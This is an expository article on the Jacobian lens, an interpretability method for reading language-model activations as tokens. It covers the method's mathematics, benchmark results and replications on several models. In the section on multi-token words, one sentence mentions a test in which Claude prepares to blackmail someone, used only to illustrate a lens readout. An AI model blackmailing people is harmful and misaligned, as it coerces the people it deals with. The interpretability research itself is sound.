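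Most users don't need to fit a lens, because Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page offers ready-made ones for 36 open models, the largest of them Llama 70B. According to *J-Space*, the lens for Gemma 3 4B was fitted on 616 passages from WikiText, a public collection of Wikipedia articles, and comes with the exact command that produced it. Anthropic released its code and many of its test prompts, but not the text it used to fit the lenses for Claude. Claude's weights aren't public either, so outside researchers can repeat the method on open models but can't recompute the lenses behind the original results.

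## Mathematical analysis of the averaged Jacobian

An average of many Jacobian matrices may not resemble any of them. Suppose that on one prompt the Jacobian multiplies h₁ by 10 and leaves h₂ unchanged, and on another it leaves h₁ unchanged and multiplies h₂ by 10. Each matrix scales one direction ten times as much as the other, but their average scales both equally, by 5.5.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, prove that in any number of dimensions, if every matrix has the same steeply falling singular values but these are assigned to directions at random, the singular values of the average all approach the same number. They also computed 768 exact Jacobians for each of four open models, from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen3 14B, on texts ranging from Swahili Wikipedia articles to database queries. In a plot of the largest singular values, the average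 was separate from the individual matrices. J_ℓ is therefore not a typical Jacobian, and if the lens works, it must be because of what remains after averaging.

### Magnitude and coherence

Take a direction v of length 1 in the activation at some layer. A context c is a prompt together with a position in it, and K(c, τ) is the Jacobian from that position to the final activation τ tokens later. The vector K(c, τ)v is then the response to a small step along v, per unit of step. Ostrow and colleagues define three quantities, with bars for the length of a vector:

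magnitude: a(v) = average over c and τ of ‖K(c, τ)v‖

lag coherence: ρ_τ(v) = (average over c of ‖average over τ of K(c, τ)v‖) / a(v)

context coherence: ρ_c(v) = ‖average over c and τ of K(c, τ)v‖ / (average over c of ‖average over τ of K(c, τ)v‖)

Magnitude measures how strongly the model transmits a step. Lag coherence measures how consistently the response keeps its direction from one later token to the next, and context coherence measures how consistently it keeps its direction from one context to another. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1, because the length of an average of several vectors can't exceed their average length.

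When we multiply the three quantities, the denominators cancel:

a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v) = ‖J v‖

Here J is the averaged matrix. (Ostrow and colleagues count only later tokens, so their J is the future-only version of the lens.) The largest singular value of J is the largest possible ‖J v‖, so the leading input direction is the one with the largest product. In this example all the responses lie along one output axis, so a single number describes each:

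| Direction | Context 1, next two tokens | Context 2, next two tokens | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steady | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| alternating | 5, −3 | 5, −3 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| context-dependent | 5, 5 | −3, −3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

The steady direction comes first even though it has half the magnitude of the others.

In a real model, responses have thousands of coordinates and can cancel when averaged without having opposite signs. The squared length of an average is the average dot product over all pairs of contexts, including each context paired with itself. Suppose 100 contexts give responses of length 5, all at right angles to one another. Of the 10,000 pairs, only the 100 self-pairs have a nonzero dot product, which is 25 for each. The squared length of the average is therefore 100 × 25 / 10,000 = 0.25, and its length is 0.5. A response of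 length 1 that points the same way in every context has an average of length 1, which is twice as long.

Averaging over token distance preserves responses that change slowly and weakens those that change quickly. Over 128 tokens, a response that starts near 1 and fades by 1 per cent per token averages 0.56. If it halves at every token, the average is below 0.01, and if it makes a quarter turn at every token, the average is zero. Ostrow and colleagues therefore propose a family of lenses that multiply the response at distance τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. With ω = π, this flips the sign at every other token, and the product for the alternating direction in the table is 4 instead of 1. Such a lens might pick up syntax, which changes from word to word, but so far they have tried it only on a toy problem.

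The product formula is an identity, which holds for any collection of matrices whatsoever. It can't tell us whether a trained model has directions that score well on all three quantities, or whether those directions have anything to do with concepts. It does connect to the lens vectors, though. Write σᵢ for the singular values of J, vᵢ and uᵢ for their input and output directions, and w for a token's row in the unembedding matrix. The token's lens vector is

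Jᵀw = Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢ · w) vᵢ

Every lens vector is thus a weighted sum of the same input directions, with σᵢ as a factor in each weight. A direction that the model transmits weakly or inconsistently contributes little to any lens vector, so the lens will tend to miss a concept stored along it, even if the concept has a one-token name.

### Transmission and variance

How much activations vary along a direction does not determine whether the averaged Jacobian keeps that direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a model of two directions. A step along h₁ always produces a response of 1, while a step along h₂ produces +1 or −1. The sign for h₂ flips at every token and is equally likely to start positive or negative. Averaging therefore keeps h₁ and erases h₂, so every lens vector points along h₁.

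None of this depends on the activations themselves. If their variance is 0.01 along h₁ and 1 along h₂, the surviving direction, h₁, explains about 1 per cent of the variance. If the variances are swapped, it explains about 99 per cent, although the averaged Jacobian is exactly the same.

Ostrow and colleagues note that this result fits the small share of activation variance found in J-space. It would fit a large share equally well, so the measured share does not test the theory. The result is more useful as a warning about methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by variance and so may place a direction with a strong, consistent effect near the bottom.

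### Tests of the theory

For the same four models, Ostrow and colleagues computed a lens from the middle of the network to its end, using 512 Wikipedia articles. They measured the three quantities for the 50 leading input directions on other kinds of text: news, dialogues, poems, contract clauses and recipes. Magnitude and both coherences fell steadily with rank, and the lens directions were more coherent than random ones in every model. Directions from PCA, and from two methods that look for slow or predictable changes, showed much less order. PCA did find directions with large magnitudes, and in Qwen3 14B these magnitudes matched those of the lens after the fifth direction.

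Part of this result was guaranteed, because the leading directions maximise the product on the text used to compute them. But the ranking might not have carried over to recipes and contracts, and each quantity might not have fallen separately. The test used one layer of each model.

A second set of experiments used a problem whose right answer can be calculated. The "text" comes from three hidden dials, each with eight positions. At each step, each dial either carries on as before, with some random drift, or jumps to a random position. About one token in five reveals all three positions and the rest are blank, so a model has to keep track of the dials to predict the next token. Ostrow and colleagues calculated the three quantities for the best possible predictor, then trained two-layer transformers on the task and computed their lenses.

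| What differs between the dials | Settings | Calculated value | Order of the dials in the transformers' lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| chance of not jumping | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | magnitude 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 | as predicted in all runs |
| turn per step | none, quarter, half | lag coherence 1, 0.35, 0.24 | as predicted, except in one run at one layer |
| consistency of the display | 0, 0.75, 1 | context coherence 0, 0.75, 1 | as predicted, with more noise |

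Lag coherence matters, for example, when a dial makes half a turn per step. If the dial points up now, it will probably point down at the next step and up again at the one after, so its effects on successive predictions nearly cancel. In the third experiment, the dials had only two positions, and the preceding token determined whether the display was reversed. For the dial with a consistency of 0, the display was reversed half the time. The transformers' context coherence for that dial was well above the zero calculated for the ideal predictor, so they didn't simply copy that predictor.

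The theory also predicts the probability at which two dials should change places in the ranking as one of them becomes less likely to jump. Across 220 transformers, the change came within about 0.07 of the predicted probability. The prediction could have failed, although a setup with three dials is much simpler than a language model.

In larger models, the Jacobian's magnitude is very unevenly spread across pairs of positions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* measures the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of source and target positions in Qwen3 8B, and a small minority of pairs accounts for most of the total. Some of the large Jacobians connect a position with itself or a near neighbour, while others involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, many others.

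The plain average also includes many weak pairs, which may add mostly noise. Keeping only the strongest 20 per cent of pairs raised the average from 18.7 to 22.1 readouts per prompt with a known intermediate concept in the top ten. Keeping only the strongest 1 per cent lowered it to 16.5, so some of the weaker pairs do carry information. Keeping only each position's effect on itself gave 17.1. That loss is smaller than expected from the results on Sonnet 4.5, where effects on later positions provided most of the lens's advantage. But the comparison did not include the logit lens, so it is unclear how much of the 17.1 needed a Jacobian.

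### The steepest direction on average

On a single prompt, the gradient of a token's score is the direction that raises the score fastest. The lens vector has the same property for the average over prompts. If g_c is the gradient in context c, a small step δ changes the score by about g_c · δ. Averaging over contexts gives

average of (g_c · δ) = (average of g_c) · δ = (lens vector) · δ

because δ is the same everywhere and comes out of the average. For a step of fixed length, this dot product is largest when δ points along the lens vector. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, give this argument for a step added at every position of the text. It works however much the contexts differ.

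In the one-neuron network, a step of length 0.1 along the lens vector for "dog", (1.5, 0.4), raises the "dog" logit by 0.285 when the neuron is on and by 0.026 when it is off, for an average of 0.155. A step of the same length along (3, −0.2), the gradient with the neuron on, raises the logit by 0.301 when the neuron is on but lowers it slightly when the neuron is off, for an average increase of 0.147.

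The property is about averages, so a lens vector can lower its token's score in some contexts. The score here is also the logit before the final normalisation divides by its scale. And the step that raises "dog" fastest will usually raise other words too. Per unit of length, a step along the lens vector for word s changes the score of word t by

(lens vector of t) · (lens vector of s) / ‖lens vector of s‖

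which for "dog" comes to 1.55 for "dog" itself, 0.97 for "cat" and 0.59 for "car". Murphy and Brostow checked these predicted side effects in 19 language models by steering each towards 300 words. The predicted and measured changes in the other words had an average rank correlation of 0.70, against almost zero when they shuffled the words. Their steps were as long as a typical activation, so the first-order prediction held up much further than calculus promises.

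Which directions are steepest depends on how we measure length. Without normalisation, we could stretch one coordinate of the residual stream and adjust all later weights to undo the stretch, which would change the steepest directions but not the model's behaviour. Murphy and Brostow prove that normalisation rules this out. It divides each activation by its length, and a stretch changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, which no fixed set of weights can undo. Only rotations and uniform rescaling remain possible, and they preserve angles. This matters for their main finding, that the lens vectors of different language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation.

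### Small changes and whole activations

Multiplying the averaged matrix J by a small change d gives a first-order prediction of that change's average effect. To read an activation, the lens multiplies J by the whole activation h instead. The result, J h, is not a first-order prediction of the output, because the lens has no constant term. For an approximation around a point h₀, that term is f(h₀) − J h₀. For example, for x²y at (2, 1), J h₀ is 12 but the function's value is 4, so the missing constant is −8.

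If one such approximation worked for two activations, the constant would cancel when their scores were compared. Comparing the "spiders" scores on two prompts, before normalisation, therefore has some first-order justification. Ranking "spiders" above "webs" within one readout has less, because the missing constant can add more to one token's score than to another's. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, through most of Sonnet 4.5's network, the Jacobian lens was further from the model's own next-token probabilities than even the logit lens.

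J h is the exact rate at which the output changes as the whole activation grows in proportion. If x and y both rise by 1 per cent from (2, 1), the first-order estimate of the rise in x²y is 0.12, and the actual rise is 0.1212. For a transformer, this is a peculiar change to consider, because normalisation removes it.

### A block that normalises its input

Take one block that adds an update to the residual stream after normalising its input:

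F(h) = h + g(norm(h))

The function g can be anything. Multiplying h by a positive number s leaves norm(h) unchanged, if we ignore the tiny constant that models add to avoid dividing by zero. So

F(sh) = sh + g(norm(h))

Now differentiate both sides with respect to s and set s = 1. By the chain rule the left side gives J h, where J is the Jacobian of F at h. On the right, the first term gives h and the second gives nothing, so

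J h = h

Whatever the block computes, its own Jacobian at h returns h unchanged. Unembedding the result gives the logit lens.

For example, let norm divide by the length of h, and let g add 10 times the first normalised coordinate to h₂. At h = (3, 4) the length is 5, so the block adds 6 and outputs (3, 10). Its Jacobian there has the rows (1, 0) and (1.28, 0.04), and multiplying by (3, 4) gives (3, 4) again. The update of 6 has vanished. (Golden's detached Jacobian avoids this by holding the divisor fixed at 5, which gives (3, 10).)

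The same holds if the block is an attention block. Scaling one position's activation doesn't change what attention passes to later positions, so its effect there is exactly zero. So when only one block remains, a Jacobian taken at the activation we want to read adds nothing to the logit lens. Any extra information must come from further layers or other contexts.

With two blocks left, the first adds an update u to h and the second reads h + u. Let A be the Jacobian of the second block's update. By the argument above, A(h + u) = 0, so A h = −A u, and the Jacobian of both blocks together gives

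J h = h + A h = h − A u

Making h larger leaves u the same size, so u becomes a smaller part of the second block's input. J h includes the resulting change in the second block's output.

The Jacobian from another context can reveal more than the one from the activation's own context. At (0, 5) the Jacobian of the example block has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), and applying it to (3, 4) gives (3, 10), the block's real output. But the Jacobian at (4, 3) turns (3, 4) into (3, 2.32), which is further from the real output than the logit lens. Averaging over prompts therefore not only reduces noise but also supplies slopes that the activation's own context can't provide, and the readout depends on which contexts are averaged.

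### Derivatives and regression

A regression misses causes that never vary in its data, as the tuned lens can. It also attributes to a concept whatever the model later computes from that concept. An average of derivatives can exclude most of these later results.

Suppose x, the strength of "basketball" in an activation, is 0 in nine prompts out of ten and 2 in the tenth. The model adds x directly to the score for "basketball", and a later neuron adds max(0, x − 1) to the score for "stadium".

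| | "basketball" | "stadium" |
|---|---|---|
| average slope | 1 | 0.1 |
| regression slope | 1 | 0.5 |
| averaged Jacobian's reading at x = 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| regression's reading at x = 2 | 2 | 1 |
| model's own score at x = 2 | 2 | 1 |

The regression predicts both scores perfectly. The averaged Jacobian mispredicts the "stadium" score, but it better reflects what the activation contains at this layer, which is basketball and nothing about stadiums yet. This fits the tuned lens's tendency to show the output before the model has computed it. But this difference between the methods depends on the later neuron being off in most contexts. If it were on in nine prompts out of ten, its average slope would be 0.9, and the Jacobian lens would show "stadium" too.

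### Stein's lemma

The two slopes for "stadium" differ because x has an odd distribution. If x follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, the average slope and the regression slope are always equal. This is *Stein's lemma*, which *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* uses to explain the Jacobian lens.

With one input, the proof is an integration by parts. Let p(x) be the probability density of x, and let f grow slowly enough that f(x)p(x) vanishes at both ends. Then

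average slope = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx

For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the slope of the density is p′(x) = −p(x)(x − μ)/σ². Substituting this gives

average slope = average of f(x)(x − μ) / σ²

which is the covariance of f(x) and x divided by the variance of x, the usual formula for a regression slope. For f(x) = max(0, x) with μ = 0, the slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so both sides equal ½. With many inputs and outputs, the lemma becomes

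average Jacobian = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

On this account the averaged Jacobian is the matrix of the best linear prediction of future final activations.

Ostrow and colleagues reject the explanation because transformer activations are far from Gaussian. A few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* gives an exact formula for the gap between the two matrices that allows for this. It estimates that both the gap and the error from curvature shrink towards the end of Qwen3 8B, and offers this as a reason the lens fails in early layers. But its total adds a squared error in the outputs to a squared error in the slopes. These have different units, so the total doesn't measure how wrong a readout is.

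Even if every activation is Gaussian, the averaged Jacobian can differ from the regression slope, because the lemma applies to a function of h alone and a final activation also depends on activations at other positions. The backward pass holds the earlier positions fixed. A regression on h doesn't, so its slope also includes the effects of whatever varies with h. Suppose the output is x + z, where x comes from the position we are reading and z from an earlier one, both with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The derivative with respect to x is 1, but the slope from regressing the output on x is 1.8.

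## Experiments that read activations

This mathematics does not guarantee that the readouts match the right concepts in a real model. To test whether they do, researchers need prompts for which they already know what the model has to work out before it answers.

### A benchmark with known intermediate concepts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses six sets of such prompts, covering facts that take two steps, associations, questions in other languages, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming verse and typing errors. Every intermediate concept is a one-token word. Gurnee and colleagues read the activation at one chosen position in each prompt.

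A lens recovers a concept at k if the concept is among its top k tokens in any layer. The share of concepts recovered is called *pass@k*. The overall score is the area under the curve of pass@k against the logarithm of k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If k runs from 1 to 100, a concept whose best rank in any layer is 10 contributes 0.5, because the lens misses it for the first half of the logarithmic scale. A best rank of 2 contributes 0.85. Moving a concept from rank 100 to rank 10 raises the score as much as moving it from 10 to 1.

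On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets and the tuned lens lowest. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens by a wide margin on other languages, order of operations, verse and typing errors, and by a modest margin on two-step facts and associations. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on associations and verse. In those two sets, the lens reads the position just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to match the model's next token gives no useful output there.

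Scoring each lens only at its best layer for each concept hides some of the difference between the lenses. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic invited, notes that intermediate concepts probably stay in the activation until late layers, where the logit lens also works well. Both lenses then receive full scores, even if the Jacobian lens found the concept in a much earlier layer.

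The score also counts only hits. Luck can't explain many of them, since ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, drawn again at each of 25 layers, would include a given word about once in 400 prompts. But a list with the right word and nine irrelevant ones gets the same credit as a list of ten related words. Someone without the answer key has to decide which words are right, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often they would choose wrongly. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't make sense of the top tokens at some positions and layers, and they haven't counted how many.

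### The three lenses side by side

Three of their examples help explain the scores. Layer numbers here are percentages of the model's depth, so layer 58 is 58 per cent of the way through the model.

| What the model is working on | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| the colour of Mars | "color", then "Mars", then "red" | fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" | "red" from layer 38 onwards |
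| 3² − 2, while copying a sentence | "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven" | "nine", then "seven" | "nine" only at lower ranks |
| the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein | a coherent series of concepts | mostly noise | the next letter of the sequence |

Gurnee and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the weaknesses of the other two lenses, so the prompts show how the lenses differ but not how often. The researchers still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice. On the spider prompt for Gemma 3 4B, where the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first from layer 22, *J-Space* found that the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

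### An arithmetic problem in three steps

Arithmetic is a stricter test because the intermediate results have to come in a certain order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answers correctly with 49. The steps are 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, and then 42 + 7 = 49.

They tracked the rank of each number at the last token of the prompt. In roughly the first third of the layers, none of the three numbers appears. All three then rise together until about layer 71, where they separate. The number 21 reaches first place, 42 reaches it about eight layers later, and 49 reaches it only in the final layers.

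The early climb is weak evidence of calculation. All three numbers rise in rank at once, including an answer the model can't have finished computing, so the lens may only be detecting that a number of about this size is coming. The order of the peaks is much stronger evidence. Three numbers would peak in the right order by chance one time in six, so a single prompt isn't enough on its own, but other evidence supports the result. When Gurnee and colleagues patched activations, the same depths mattered for the calculation. The reviewer also notes that directions computed from average differences in activations, without any Jacobian, give the same bands of layers. The boundaries between the bands may be less sharp than they look, because the analysis samples only 25 layers.

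### False alarms and missing concepts

Another experiment checks whether concepts appear in the lens's output when they shouldn't. Sonnet 4.5 copies the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens's top token is "orange" across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appears near it. Over many trials, Gurnee and colleagues counted how often the target concept ranked first at any layer or position. Without an instruction, the rate was close to zero, so the lens doesn't produce the target concept by itself.

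In a control where the prompt only mentioned the concept, it still ranked first on most trials, and telling the model to focus on it raised that rate only a little. Telling the model not to think about the concept produced about the same rate as mentioning it. The rate fell well below that only when the prompt called the concept irrelevant to the task. A high rank for "orange" is therefore good evidence that the prompt mentioned oranges, but not that the model is focusing on them as instructed.

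The lens is less accurate on harder tasks. When the model had to count the characters in a 40-character line, the readout included "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". For Opus 4.5, the top-ranked number matched the true count in 14 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt's wording. Some of the errors may come from the model rather than the lens, because silent counting is difficult.

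The lens can also fail to show information that the model is using, so an empty readout doesn't show that the model lacks it. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it breaks the line at about the right column, which requires some estimate of the line's length. Yet no number appears in the readouts. If the prompt asks for the length of the same line, the model answers "46" and numbers appear in the readouts at 20 positions. Across eleven passages, the count was almost never readable during ordinary continuation.

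### Which layers are readable

On Sonnet 4.5, the readouts make sense from about layer 38 to layer 92. Gurnee and colleagues place the boundaries there because several statistics change at about the same depths:

- Before layer 38, the scores look nearly random. After it, a few tokens stand out sharply from the rest.
- Within the range, the top token tends to persist from one position to the next, as one would expect of a topic or a task. Outside it, the top token changes almost as much as in shuffled text.
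- After layer 92, the readouts switch to the model's next token.

The researchers also tried to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few lens vectors with non-negative weights. They call the set of activations that can be written this way the *J-space*. Before layer 38, adding lens vectors improved the reconstruction barely more than adding random directions. Within the readable range, about 25 lens vectors typically did better than random ones, but together they explained at most 10 per cent more of the activation's variance. A list of top tokens therefore omits most of what an activation contains, even in the best layers.

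The early layers may appear blank because the model has not yet formed any concepts it could put into words, or because the lens cannot read them. All these statistics come from the lens, so they can't show which explanation is correct.

An experiment that doesn't use the lens suggests that the model's processing does change near layer 38. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", Gurnee and colleagues filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. They varied the proportions and measured how far each layer's activation lay along the line from the activation for one country to the activation for the other. In early layers, it moved roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country until the mixture reached a threshold, then jumped to the other. So the model seems to resolve the mixture into one country at the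 depth where the lens's readouts begin to make sense. Some content is readable earlier, though, since an unmixed country appears in the lens after only a few layers.

Other evidence suggests that the lens itself contributes to the blank. In early layers, the lens vectors for the whole vocabulary lie close to a small subspace, so the scores of all the tokens depend on relatively few numbers. Such a lens couldn't separate many concepts even if the activation did. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) also found that averaging over only the pairs of positions with the largest Jacobians revealed some intermediate concepts earlier than the standard lens did. At least part of the blank must therefore come from the averaging, though nobody has shown how much.

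### The contrary result on GPT-2

The failed replication on GPT-2, a forum post, tested next-token ranks on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. (In the remaining layer, the median ranks were 220 and 221, which is a tie for practical purposes.)

This doesn't contradict the benchmark, because the two tests measure different things. A lens that shows "spiders" after "the animal that spins webs has" scores lower on one test and higher on the other.

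The result of a second GPT-2 test is harder to explain away, because the test scored tokens up to five places ahead, where a lens built largely from effects on later positions ought to do well. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens was worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 *nats* (units of log-probability). A gap of 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at the nearest position to 7.3 at the furthest.

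Sample size is an unlikely explanation. The first GPT-2 lens was fitted on only 30 passages, but one fitted on 150 gave practically the same result, and on Sonnet 4.5 ten passages were enough to beat the logit lens on the benchmark. The evidence on model size comes from only two models, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million), which is too few to establish a trend. The gap is smaller in GPT-2 medium at every distance, but in that model it widens further ahead.

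Token frequency matters more. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed list of numbers to every activation, and the unembedding matrix turns that list into a fixed bonus for each token. The bonus is generally larger for common tokens, and its correlation with the logarithm of token frequency is 0.66. Both lenses include the bonus, and removing it made their rankings much worse. At the first layer, the median rank of the model's next token went from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still did better in all 11 layers, so the bonus explains much of the apparent accuracy of both lenses but not the difference between them.

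The replication reports this check only for the next-token test. Frequency could matter even more for tokens several places ahead, where a good guess is often a comma or "the". Log-probability heavily penalises a lens that gives nearly all its probability to a few specific words and almost none to common ones. The result is strong evidence that the Jacobian lens predicts text poorly in these models. The replication didn't run the six-set benchmark, so it is unknown whether the lens also fails to find intermediate concepts in them.

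One of its failed fixes kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in the Jacobian lens's matrices. The lens then beat the logit lens on next-token rank in 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens came first across all 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas and spaces. Because such tokens are common, a lens can do well on next-token rank even when its output barely depends on the activation. The benchmark is less exposed to this problem because its target words are ones like "Mars".

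### Results on other models

An independent run of the benchmark makes it harder to attribute the GPT-2 result to model size alone. The web tutorial *The Jacobian lens* fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has just over twice as many parameters as GPT-2 medium. The fitting used 100 Wikipedia passages and took about 11 hours on a laptop. For the benchmark, the tutorial used the prompts that Anthropic released.

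| Prompt set | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| typing errors | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| two-step facts | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| other languages | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| associations | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| verse | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The Jacobian lens does better on every set, but the last two rows are too close to zero to be strong evidence. A model this small may not plan its rhymes, so there may be no plan to detect. The margin is wider on two-step facts than on other languages, which was not the case on Sonnet 4.5, so how much a given kind of task benefits varies between models. At layer 17 of 24, where the advantage was greatest, the Jacobian lens ranked 59.5 per cent of the concepts better than the logit lens did, and the logit lens did at least as well on the rest.

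One of the tutorial's examples shows that a lens can find a relevant concept in the activations even when the model answers wrongly. The prompt is "La saison après l'été est l'" ("The season after summer is"). In the middle of the model, the Jacobian lens ranks "season" second, while the logit lens ranks it below the top 900. But "season" is a translation of a word in the prompt, and the model gives "année" (year) a probability of 67 per cent and the correct answer, "automne" (autumn), only 2.3 per cent.

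How much the Jacobian adds also depends on how well the logit lens already works. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites tests in which the logit lens failed entirely on the BLOOM and OPT model families. On GPT-2 small, however, the next token's median rank under the logit lens was 43 or better at every layer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which includes models that run the same layers repeatedly, reports a similar contrast. One model had to evoke a ball without naming it, and wrote of "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere". At layer 42, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already found the right word everywhere, though weakly, and the Jacobian lens only made it stand out more.

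### The invited replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

The invited reviewer worked with two research scholars, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, on a larger open model. For *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, they fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 passages and wrote new prompts that suited the model's abilities. The results were mixed:

| Prompt set | Outcome |
|---|---|
| other languages, typing errors | replicated |
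| associations | low scores, but judged a success on inspection |
| two-step facts | weak, and hard to separate from the effect of the answer itself |
| verse, arithmetic | failed |

The conclusion that the associations set replicated deserves some caution, because the reviewer reached it after the planned score had come out badly. The new prompts accepted only one right word each. The reviewer instead relied on related words ranking much higher than others, which is a reasonable reading of the lists.

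The score also differs from Anthropic's. It is the harmonic mean of the ranks, which a few excellent results can dominate. If a lens ranks one concept 1st and another 1,000th, the harmonic mean is about 2.

The failure on arithmetic is puzzling because the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B did well on order of operations with Anthropic's own prompts. A problem with the new prompts or code is therefore more likely than a lack of ability in the larger model, and the reviewer mentions experimenter error as a possibility. The reviewer also found the boundaries between groups of layers less clear than in Sonnet 4.5, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle. The reviewer still considers the core claims replicated, and expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses and to produce many false positives.

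### Chinese tokens that mark ambiguity

Some of the Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary hold a whole phrase. In the review's most surprising result, the lens showed tokens such as 什么意思 ("what meaning") and 是什么意思 ("what does it mean") after the line "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break. "Song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. The text could be ordinary prose until the line break, so it makes sense for the model to reclassify the text at that point.

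Four such tokens also appeared on crossword clues, tweets, wordplay and gibberish, mostly at punctuation marks and line breaks, and were much rarer on Wikipedia articles. When the researchers added text that clarified the meaning, the tokens became less common and the genre appeared earlier. The tokens also appeared fairly often in ordinary chats, but the researchers had not yet checked whether the sentences there were ambiguous.

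If the interpretation is right, the lens can sometimes show what kind of processing a model is doing as well as which concepts it is handling. The reviewer suspects that English-centred models have such states too, but English has no common single token for "what does this mean", so the same state might have no lens vector in those models. What the lens can show therefore depends partly on how the tokenizer divides text.

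The vocabulary can also bias the readouts toward some words. When Sonnet 4.5 is asked for the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", its readouts include the English word "big", which suggests that the model works partly in English. The reviewer says "big" might instead appear because English tokens have longer rows in the unembedding matrix. Each score is a dot product with a token's row, so a token with a longer row has more extreme scores, both high and low, and reaches the top of the list more often.

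The effect could be large. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, and a typical token reaches the top ten of 100,000 once in 10,000 readings. That requires a score about 3.7 standard deviations above average. If a token's vector is twice as long, its scores vary twice as much, so the same score is only 1.86 of its own standard deviations above average. It reaches the top ten about 3 per cent of the time, or 300 times as often. A fair comparison between two words should therefore take into account how unusual each score is for that word, as well as which score is higher.

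### Words that take several tokens

In a test where Claude prepares to blackmail someone, the Jacobian lens shows only the fragment "black", which a reader might take for a colour. On a question that depends on photosynthesis, it shows only "phot". Similarly, it shows only part of a number such as 21 in models that split numbers into single digits.

One can't simply take the gradient for the whole word. The later tokens of "photosynthesis" become likely only after the model has written the earlier ones, so their probabilities depend on text that doesn't exist yet. Gurnee and colleagues propose a *template lens* that avoids derivatives altogether:

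1. List about 12,700 common words, whatever their length in tokens.
2. For each word w, have Claude write short passages that lead naturally to w but stop just before it.
3. Run the model on the passages and average the activations at the last position. Call the result μ_w.
4. Subtract the average μ for the other words, and multiply by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix Σ.

The direction for the word is then

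t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. For example, suppose the average for a word differs from the others by 1 along each of two independent directions, with variances of 100 and 1. If λ is negligible, t_w is (0.01, 1), so the lens relies almost entirely on the second direction, where a difference of 1 is unusual.

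Stein's lemma connects this to the Jacobian lens. If the lemma's conditions held, t_w would match the average gradient of the probability of saying w. They don't hold in a transformer, so the lemma gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

The template lens works on longer words. On 126 two-step questions whose intermediate concepts had one to four tokens, Gurnee and colleagues counted how often each lens ranked the concept in its top ten. The Jacobian lens did well on one-token concepts but sharply worse as concepts got longer, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length, though slightly worse than the Jacobian lens on single tokens. In the examples above, it shows "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words.

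The repair has drawbacks. The template lens finds whatever distinguishes the passages before a word, whether or not the model uses it to produce the word. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers instead of the intermediate concept. Certain words also kept appearing where they had no evident relevance, and the researchers removed them from the list. In the final layer, when the model's next word was on the list, the template lens had it in its top ten only 67 per cent of the time. Each word takes a few hundred forward passes, so at 300 per word the whole list needs 3.8 million. The lens also cannot show any word that is not on the list.

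### Relations between concepts

Neither lens shows how concepts fit together. A readout with "dog", "cat" and "chase" doesn't show which animal is chasing the other. If the model stores "the dog that chases" and "the dog that runs away" along different directions, both may raise the same score for "dog", so the list doesn't distinguish them. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the model organises its concepts into roles and relations that such a list can't show. Adding longer words to the vocabulary doesn't solve this problem.

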